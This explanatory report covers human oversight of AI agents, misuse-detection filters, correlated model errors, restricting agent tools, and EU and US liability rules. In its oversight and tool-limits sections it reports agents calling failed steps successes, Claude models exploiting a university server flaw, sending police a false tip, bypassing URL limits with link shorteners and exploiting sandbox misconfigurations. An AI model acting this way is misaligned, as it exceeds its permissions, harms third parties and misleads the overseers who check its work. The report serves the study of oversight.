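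A summary is different because the model is doing the reviewer's own job. Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to read a file and 5 minutes to read a summary of it. To be sure the summary omits nothing important, the officer has to read the file as well, so the task takes 45 minutes instead of the 40 it would take without AI. Relins and Birks conclude that forces can't have both meaningful review and the time savings they hope for.

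Scout is a partial counterexample, since it saved clinicians time in Duke's trial. Its citations let them check a dose without reading the whole record, but they can't use citations to find facts that the answer omits. Reviewing an answer is therefore more practical when someone asks a specific question than when they ask for everything important in a file.

Agents give reviewers much more to follow, including plans, tool calls, results and messages between components. The agents also often ask for permission as they work, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving these requests stop paying attention to them. In one study, even experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Agents can also report a failed step as a success.

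The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare emergency when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues think this applies to AI agents, and that training could make it worse. If a developer treats users' approval as a sign of success, tired users will reward confident plans that are easy to skim, and the agent will learn to produce more of them.

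Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, check related actions together rather than one by one, take breaks and regularly do the work without AI. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who catches only 12 of 20 planted errors is probably missing a good share of the real ones too. The main drawback of planting errors is that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers might use the results to judge staff.

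One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but say these may not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and a convincing one can make people less critical. Some people also expect alignment research to make oversight unnecessary, but this depends on progress that nobody has yet demonstrated. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues use comes from earlier kinds of automation or from users' self-reports, so it is unclear how large these effects are with agents.

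Autonomy causes much of the difficulty of oversight. A trading bot is narrow, but if it makes 10,000 trades a day, nobody can approve each one. Its owner can at least set a simple limit, such as stopping after a certain loss. Generality makes supervision harder in a different way, because an agent that works on tax, software and contract law needs a supervisor who understands all three.

### Using AI to detect misuse

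People can't read every request, so a company can have another AI system read them and flag harmful ones. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found that general models did this better than specialised systems, even though the task seems suited to a specialised system. They tested five specialised products and several general models on 990 ordinary prompts, ranging from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. They gave the general models a simple instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or not. The table shows some of the results.

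| System | Type | Direct harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
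| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper's summary appears to swap the headings of its two detection columns, so this table follows its more detailed results by type of harm.)

LLM Guard caught four in five disguised requests but almost no direct ones. Mariaccia and colleagues think that products like this detect the form of known attacks rather than harmful content. A customer who knew this could still use LLM Guard alongside another filter, but it would give poor protection on its own.

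The last column matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and undisguised. At these rates, GPT-4 and NeMo would each catch about 860 of them. But GPT-4 would also flag about 15,000 harmless requests, and NeMo about 189,000. NeMo's false-alarm rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, but even the low end would produce about three times as many false alarms as GPT-4.

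NeMo uses GPT-3.5, an older general model, with elaborate instructions, so it is not purely specialised and its results partly reflect that model's age. The study covered only five products and left out the filters that large AI companies use internally. It also found that general models often answer requests they can recognise as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. A company can therefore gain protection by having the same model judge a request separately before answering it.

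Newer research makes specialisation look more useful. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tested filters on 32,460 examples covering 15 kinds of harm. They found different harms need different dividing lines, which are hard to fit into a single filter, and sending each request to a specialised filter worked better. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trained small detectors on the internal activity of general models. These detectors beat specialised filters that other developers had made by fine-tuning the same models.

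Recognising harm in an unfamiliar form takes broad knowledge, so a good detector has to be built on a general model. Further specialised training can still help, and a small detector that reads activity the model already produces uses less compute than a second large model.

### When everyone relies on the same model

If many organisations use one model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. The best-known version of this argument is about hiring. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared way of scoring candidates can look best to each employer yet lead to a worse overall outcome than separate, less consistent judgements would.

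Suppose five employers each use their own method, and each method wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, only 1 good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. A shared algorithm that wrongly rejects 5% is better for any one employer. But if all five adopt it, 1 good applicant in 20 is rejected by all five, and no employer can catch the others' mistakes.

Using different models doesn't make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had made them. Better models won't necessarily produce more shared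 failures overall, because they also make fewer errors.

The same study simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants randomly, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). Some of the 20% were presumably poor matches whom any sensible employer would reject, so the gap overstates the harm from shared errors.

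Forecasting shows what this does to second opinions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 past events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If each model's errors vary by the same amount, averaging three forecasts leaves this share of the original variance:

(1 + 2 × 0.77) ÷ 3 = 0.85

Averaging therefore removes only 15% of the variance, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since any sensible forecaster will be wrong about a real surprise. The models were also old, but a newer paper, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), reports a similar result for software. Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, and found that a majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their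 errors were independent.

Organisations can choose models that fail differently, but the developer's name is a poor guide to which models do. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions, because two models' combined text compresses further when they write in similar patterns. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much correlated failure on other tests as the most similar pairs, though still more than chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that any such figure depends on what researchers count as chance agreement and which models and questions they include.

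Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. Suppose three people apply for two jobs at different firms, and every ranking is equally likely. Each person has a one in three chance of not getting a job, whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. If they share one, the first firm hires its favourite and the second hires the runner-up.

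This is a good reply about hiring, but it doesn't apply to every use of AI. If every hospital's model misses the same kind of tumour, no other patient benefits from the error. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that separate algorithms can collectively use more information than a single algorithm of similar quality. They suggest combining several algorithms into one shared system, which could do at least as well as the separate algorithms, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

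Their other argument is that faults may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm. The developer of a hosted model can then correct a fault for all customers at once, whereas 500 separately built systems might each need their own repair. But the fix won't automatically reach downloaded copies, and it can't undo harm done before anyone noticed the fault. Bad updates spread just as quickly. Stein warns that a single bad update to a widely used model could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure, and reports that some regulators already track how much important institutions depend on a few models.

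Specialised systems can create the same problem if many organisations buy the same one. Hedden and Raghavan mention a job applicant who was rejected by one employer after another and later learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. A general model can spread a fault further, because employers, hospitals and police forces may all be using it.

### Limits on what a model can reach

An organisation that can't test or supervise everything an agent might do can give the agent fewer tools, which narrows the system without changing the model. Removing six of an agent's ten tools cuts the number of possible ten-step sequences of tool calls from 10 billion to about 1 million. Stein points out that a misaligned agent with only analysis tools could deceive its users but couldn't take harmful actions itself.

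Anthropic used this kind of limit in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude models had done things on real websites that nobody intended. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, which the police system marked as spam. Anthropic considers the real-world effects of these incidents minimal.

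The false tip shows why instructions are a weak substitute for permissions. Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. A tool that could load pages but not submit forms would have prevented the tip whatever the model intended. Such limits must be well designed, though, because several models used link-shortening services to get round a restriction on the length of web addresses.

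Cutting off internet access is a blunt measure because it also stops evaluators from seeing how an agent handles real websites. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic moved some evaluations offline and abandoned others, and will keep the restriction until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. In tests, Anthropic's new detection tools blocked all the reported incidents. This is only modest evidence that the tools would block future incidents, because Anthropic already knew what these looked like.

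Permissions can also fail through human error. Anthropic searched its evaluation records for escapes from sandboxes, the closed environments where it runs tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that no model broke out of a sandbox to reach outside resources in the tests run with its sandbox software, but that models made use of mistakes in how staff had set sandboxes up. None of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere. The company added a system that blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

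### Who is responsible when connected agents fail

The developer and the customer of a specialised system often work together, so both know what it is for and can foresee much of what might go wrong. Wang and colleagues contrast this with general models, where one company trains the model, another may fine-tune it and a third may build it into a product. The first company can't foresee every use. Once the others have changed the model, it may also be impossible to separate the finished system into parts and tell which company's part caused a failure.

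Networks of agents make oversight harder. Suppose an insurer uses three agents to handle a claim. The first reads the customer's letter and misses a sentence saying that the policyholder has died. The second calculates a payment without checking whether the policyholder is alive. The third sends the money to the policyholder's account.

An investigator could look for a decisive step, one whose correction would have prevented the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this definition and notes that a failed job may contain several such steps. Here there are three, because any of the agents could have caught the problem. The companies behind the agents would still have to agree on who was responsible for catching it.

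Software isn't yet good at finding the decisive steps in a failure. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that outperformed seven others on records of failed jobs. Its answers matched human or other reference labels for the responsible agent 66.8% of the time, and for the decisive step 57.6% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable alternatives, because a failure can have several decisive steps. But the method had records of what the agents did, whereas an investigator may have only part of the record if the agents belong to different companies. The proposed agent markets would help by tying each agent to a legal owner.

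Specialised components make an investigation easier if someone has specified what they should do. If the insurer uses an ordinary payment calculator instead of the second agent, an investigator can re-enter the same figures and check whether the result follows the policy's rules. If it does, the fault lies with whatever supplied the figures or whoever wrote the rules. A general agent told to "handle the payment" has no such specification, so the companies may disagree about whether checking for a death was part of its job.

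## Whether the law should regulate the model or its use

When several companies contribute to a failure, as with the insurer's payment to a dead policyholder, legislators can settle some of the argument in advance by giving each company defined duties. They can impose these duties on anyone who supplies AI for a particular use, such as hiring or diagnosis, or on a model's developer, however customers use the model. The choice matters a great deal for a general-purpose model but hardly at all for a credit-scoring model, which has only one use.

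### Why general models make poor targets

Wang and colleagues think legislators should usually regulate uses. Specialised systems for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar concerns about discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation, and one law can cover them all. A general model can screen job applicants, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and fix code. The story might be unsuitable for children, the contract might reveal a client's secrets, and the code might contain a security hole. It is hard to write one rule about the model that deals with all three problems.

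The different uses of a general-purpose model share its technical features, such as its size and the computation used to train it. Regulators can measure those features easily, but the features are a poor guide to harm. A computing threshold could miss a misinformation bot that took little computation to train and cover a harmless climate model that took a lot.

Developers can also design around technical rules. Wang and colleagues compare this to the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targets one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops fall outside the law, though they may be just as risky.

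Lawmakers can also make the mistake of applying rules that suit specialised tools to general-purpose AI. A bill in New Mexico would have made developers disclose which factors in the data produced an output. A lender could do that for a credit score, but nobody can do it in the same way for a chatbot's answer.

The other argument is about the supply chain. Courts usually hold a company liable only for harm it could have foreseen, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. The developer of a general model is in a similar position for many of its uses. Under US product law, a company that supplies a part for someone else's product is also generally liable only if the part was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in building it in. A court can apply this rule to a car's brakes because they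 remain a separate part of the finished car. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court would have to work out what each company's training did.

Wang and colleagues expect this to make lawsuits longer and more expensive, but they don't conclude that developers should escape responsibility. Only a few developers make the leading models, and they control what they release. Under Aguirre's proposal for joint and several liability, the victim wouldn't have to work out how responsibility is divided along the chain, though the companies would still have to do so among themselves.

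### Abilities that exist before anyone chooses a use

The best argument for regulating the model itself is that some dangerous abilities don't depend on its intended use. Anthropic didn't build Claude Mythos Preview for hacking, but the model could write working exploits as soon as it was trained. Rules on use work for a hospital or lender that wants to obey the law, but a criminal won't declare an intended purpose. If the model's weights are public by the time a criminal uses it, nobody can withdraw it.

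The developer is also the only company that can act early enough, by filtering virology out of the training data or confining it to a removable module, and by testing the model before anyone else has it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a general principle that an organisation should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or far more than others in the chain. For dangerous capabilities, that organisation is nearly always the developer, while for fairness in hiring it is more often the company that builds or uses the hiring tool.

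Wang and colleagues concede much of this. They accept rules on the technology itself if rules on use are impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Nuclear safety law works this way because punishing someone after a meltdown would come too late. They also accept that AI may create a comparable risk in biology.

So the disagreement is mostly about how many risks meet those conditions. Help with biological weapons and serious hacking probably meets them, but unfair hiring doesn't. The amount of computation used in training is a crude way to pick out the models that need checking, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas tests of ability require a model to test.

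### Which models the EU counts as general

The European Union's AI Act uses both approaches. It has one set of rules for developers of general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" uses.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. These criteria are hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train probably qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission, which is the EU's executive, will base its enforcement on them.

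A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ on the same text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market.

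The simple test can give the wrong answer, so the model's actual range of tasks takes priority. The Commission's examples include these models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations:

| Model | Passes the simple test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad web text | Yes | Probably |
| Speech transcriber | Yes, because it writes text | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Song generator | Yes, because it sings lyrics | No, if it can only make music |
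| Chess or video-game player | No | No |
| Weather model | No | No |

This answers part of Wang and colleagues' complaint, since the rules wouldn't accidentally cover a large climate model. It also means that a powerful but narrow model can fall outside them, however much damage it could do in its field.

Developers of general-purpose models have to document them for the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most open-source developers are exempt from the documentation requirement. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer loses that exemption and must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and other attacks.

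### When a customer becomes a developer

A company that fine-tunes someone else's general model can become the legal provider of a new one. The European Commission's indicative threshold is one third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A hospital that fine-tunes a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of its own records uses about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

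Almost no hospital will cross this threshold, by design. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes shouldn't be "unduly burdened". According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later versions count as part of the same model's life. Another company that crosses it must document only its own changes. But if the model has systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties for that risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

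The threshold of a third of the original computation is sensible for paperwork but a poor indicator of danger. A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and Shilov and colleagues found that brief retraining restored knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Both can be done with far less computation than the threshold.

### High-risk uses, and who answers for them

The Act's other main set of rules covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether a system is covered depends on its "intended purpose", which the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, having a person involved doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

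A general assistant is hard to classify by purpose because its purpose is nearly everything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, would count a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the system to rank applicants. The draft isn't binding, but it would stop a provider from avoiding the rules just by being vague about what the system is for.

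The duties can also move. Another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system
- substantially modifies one, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general one, so that it becomes high-risk.

If a recruitment agency turns a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting applicants, for example, the agency takes over the provider's duties for that tool. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. But these requirements don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious developer will presumably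 always specify this, so the agency will have to meet its duties without that information.

Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Companies that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models aren't, even if they give the model away. The amendments also made breaches of both rules punishable by fines.

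### What applies in December 2026

Most of the high-risk rules aren't in force yet. The amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the amending regulation give these dates:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
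| August 2026 | Fines for those developers, and duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts |

The rules on passing duties along the chain are part of the high-risk rules, so they do not apply yet either. For now, the EU regulates general-purpose models more fully than most uses of AI, although its law was designed to regulate both. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

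The new ban combines the two approaches. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make the forbidden images, or by selling a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images without significant technical modification. Developers may still build the underlying ability. A person or company using the system breaks the ban only by using it to make the forbidden images.

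Wang and colleagues had suggested that regulating the technology might be justified in some cases, for example by requiring filters against such images. The same approach could suit other dangerous abilities, since it keeps a general model legal but makes its developer responsible for an obvious misuse. It would be harder to apply to virology, where useful and harmful knowledge overlap.

### A diagnostic product and a chatbot

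In US medical device law, nearly everything depends on a product's intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent largely from what the maker says about the product.

A company that sells an app for detecting skin cancer has to meet the FDA's rules for medical devices, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and makes no medical claims for it generally doesn't. The two products could run on the same model and give the same answer about the same photo of a mole.

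In 2016, Congress exempted some software for health professionals from the rules for medical devices, provided that the professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, or software for patients. The FDA relaxed its approach to products that give a doctor a single recommendation when it revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against these products if only one option is clinically appropriate and the products meet the other conditions.

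The weakness of this approach is that it demands the most from specialised developers who are open about what their product does. A developer that tests its product on skin moles and advertises the results is regulated as a medical device maker, while one that says nothing about moles may avoid the rules even if thousands of people send it photographs. Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, a provider that says nothing about high-risk uses may be treated as intending them. This makes the rules harder to evade, but it could also bring many ordinary assistants under rules written for specialised products.

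### The bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress have focused on regulating models. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | What that feature attaches to |
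|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The model, through evaluation and the power to block it |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before release | The release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The developer, and the harm its model does |

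The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act differs most from both approaches because it requires neither a computing threshold nor a list of uses. It might apply to cases like the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, which no list of high-risk uses would have included. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

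Wang and colleagues' objection to testing a model apart from its uses applies to all of these evaluations. They were writing about California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause critical harm. The objection is a good reason not to rely on such tests for everyday harms, but a model that can break into a company network by itself is dangerous enough to test before release.

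### An agent that calls someone else's model

Suppose a software company sells a lender an agent that handles loan applications. The agent runs on a general model from one developer and calls a credit-scoring model from another. Under the EU's rules, each of these four companies would have different obligations.

| Company | In December 2026 | Added from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, plus safety duties if the model poses systemic risk | A written agreement to help the agent's maker comply |
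| Maker of the scoring model | Nothing under the high-risk rules | Full duties for a high-risk system, and a similar agreement |
| Maker of the agent | Designing it so that applicants know they are dealing with AI | Full duties for the whole agent |
| Lender | Few duties specific to lending | The duties of a user of high-risk AI, or a provider's if it rebrands the agent |

The first and third rows reflect a division that PPC Land describes in its report on the guidelines, in which the upstream developer keeps the duties for the model and the company that builds it into a product takes on the duties for the system. Covington, a law firm, likewise reports that the provider has the duty to design a chatbot so that people know what it is.

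Suppose the agent reads an applicant's monthly income as annual income and sends the wrong figure to the scoring model, which correctly calculates a very poor score from it. A law that covered only general models would do little to help the applicant, because misreading a payslip isn't a systemic risk. A law on use would rightly make the agent's maker responsible for testing the whole process. The written agreements are still essential, because the maker needs to know how often the general model misreads documents and how the scoring model handles an implausible figure.

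This chain is easier to trace than one that involves fine-tuning, because the two models stay separate and a log of the call would show which figure went in and which score came out. The older rule about components could work quite well here if someone keeps the log.

The provider is harder to identify if nobody sells a lending product. A lender might connect a general agent to the scoring model through MCP in an afternoon. The lender would probably become the provider of a new high-risk system, perhaps without realising it. But if the agent's maker had advertised it for any kind of office work and excluded no uses, the agent would already count as high-risk under the draft guidelines. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels research centre on regulation, warns that real supply chains are often much more complex and changeable than the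 roles in the Act.

Regulating the model and regulating its use both work less well when the specialised model designs proteins instead of scoring loans. Someone who asks an agent to use it for a weapon is already committing a crime, but the high-risk rules don't list protein design as a use. The rules for general-purpose models cover the agent's model, so its developer may have to test for and block such misuse. Those rules don't cover the protein model if, like the weather model, it is narrow and can't generate language. Its maker could publish it for anyone to download and have no obligations under either set of rules. To close that gap, legislators would need a rule that covers any model with a dangerous ability, whether general or specialised.
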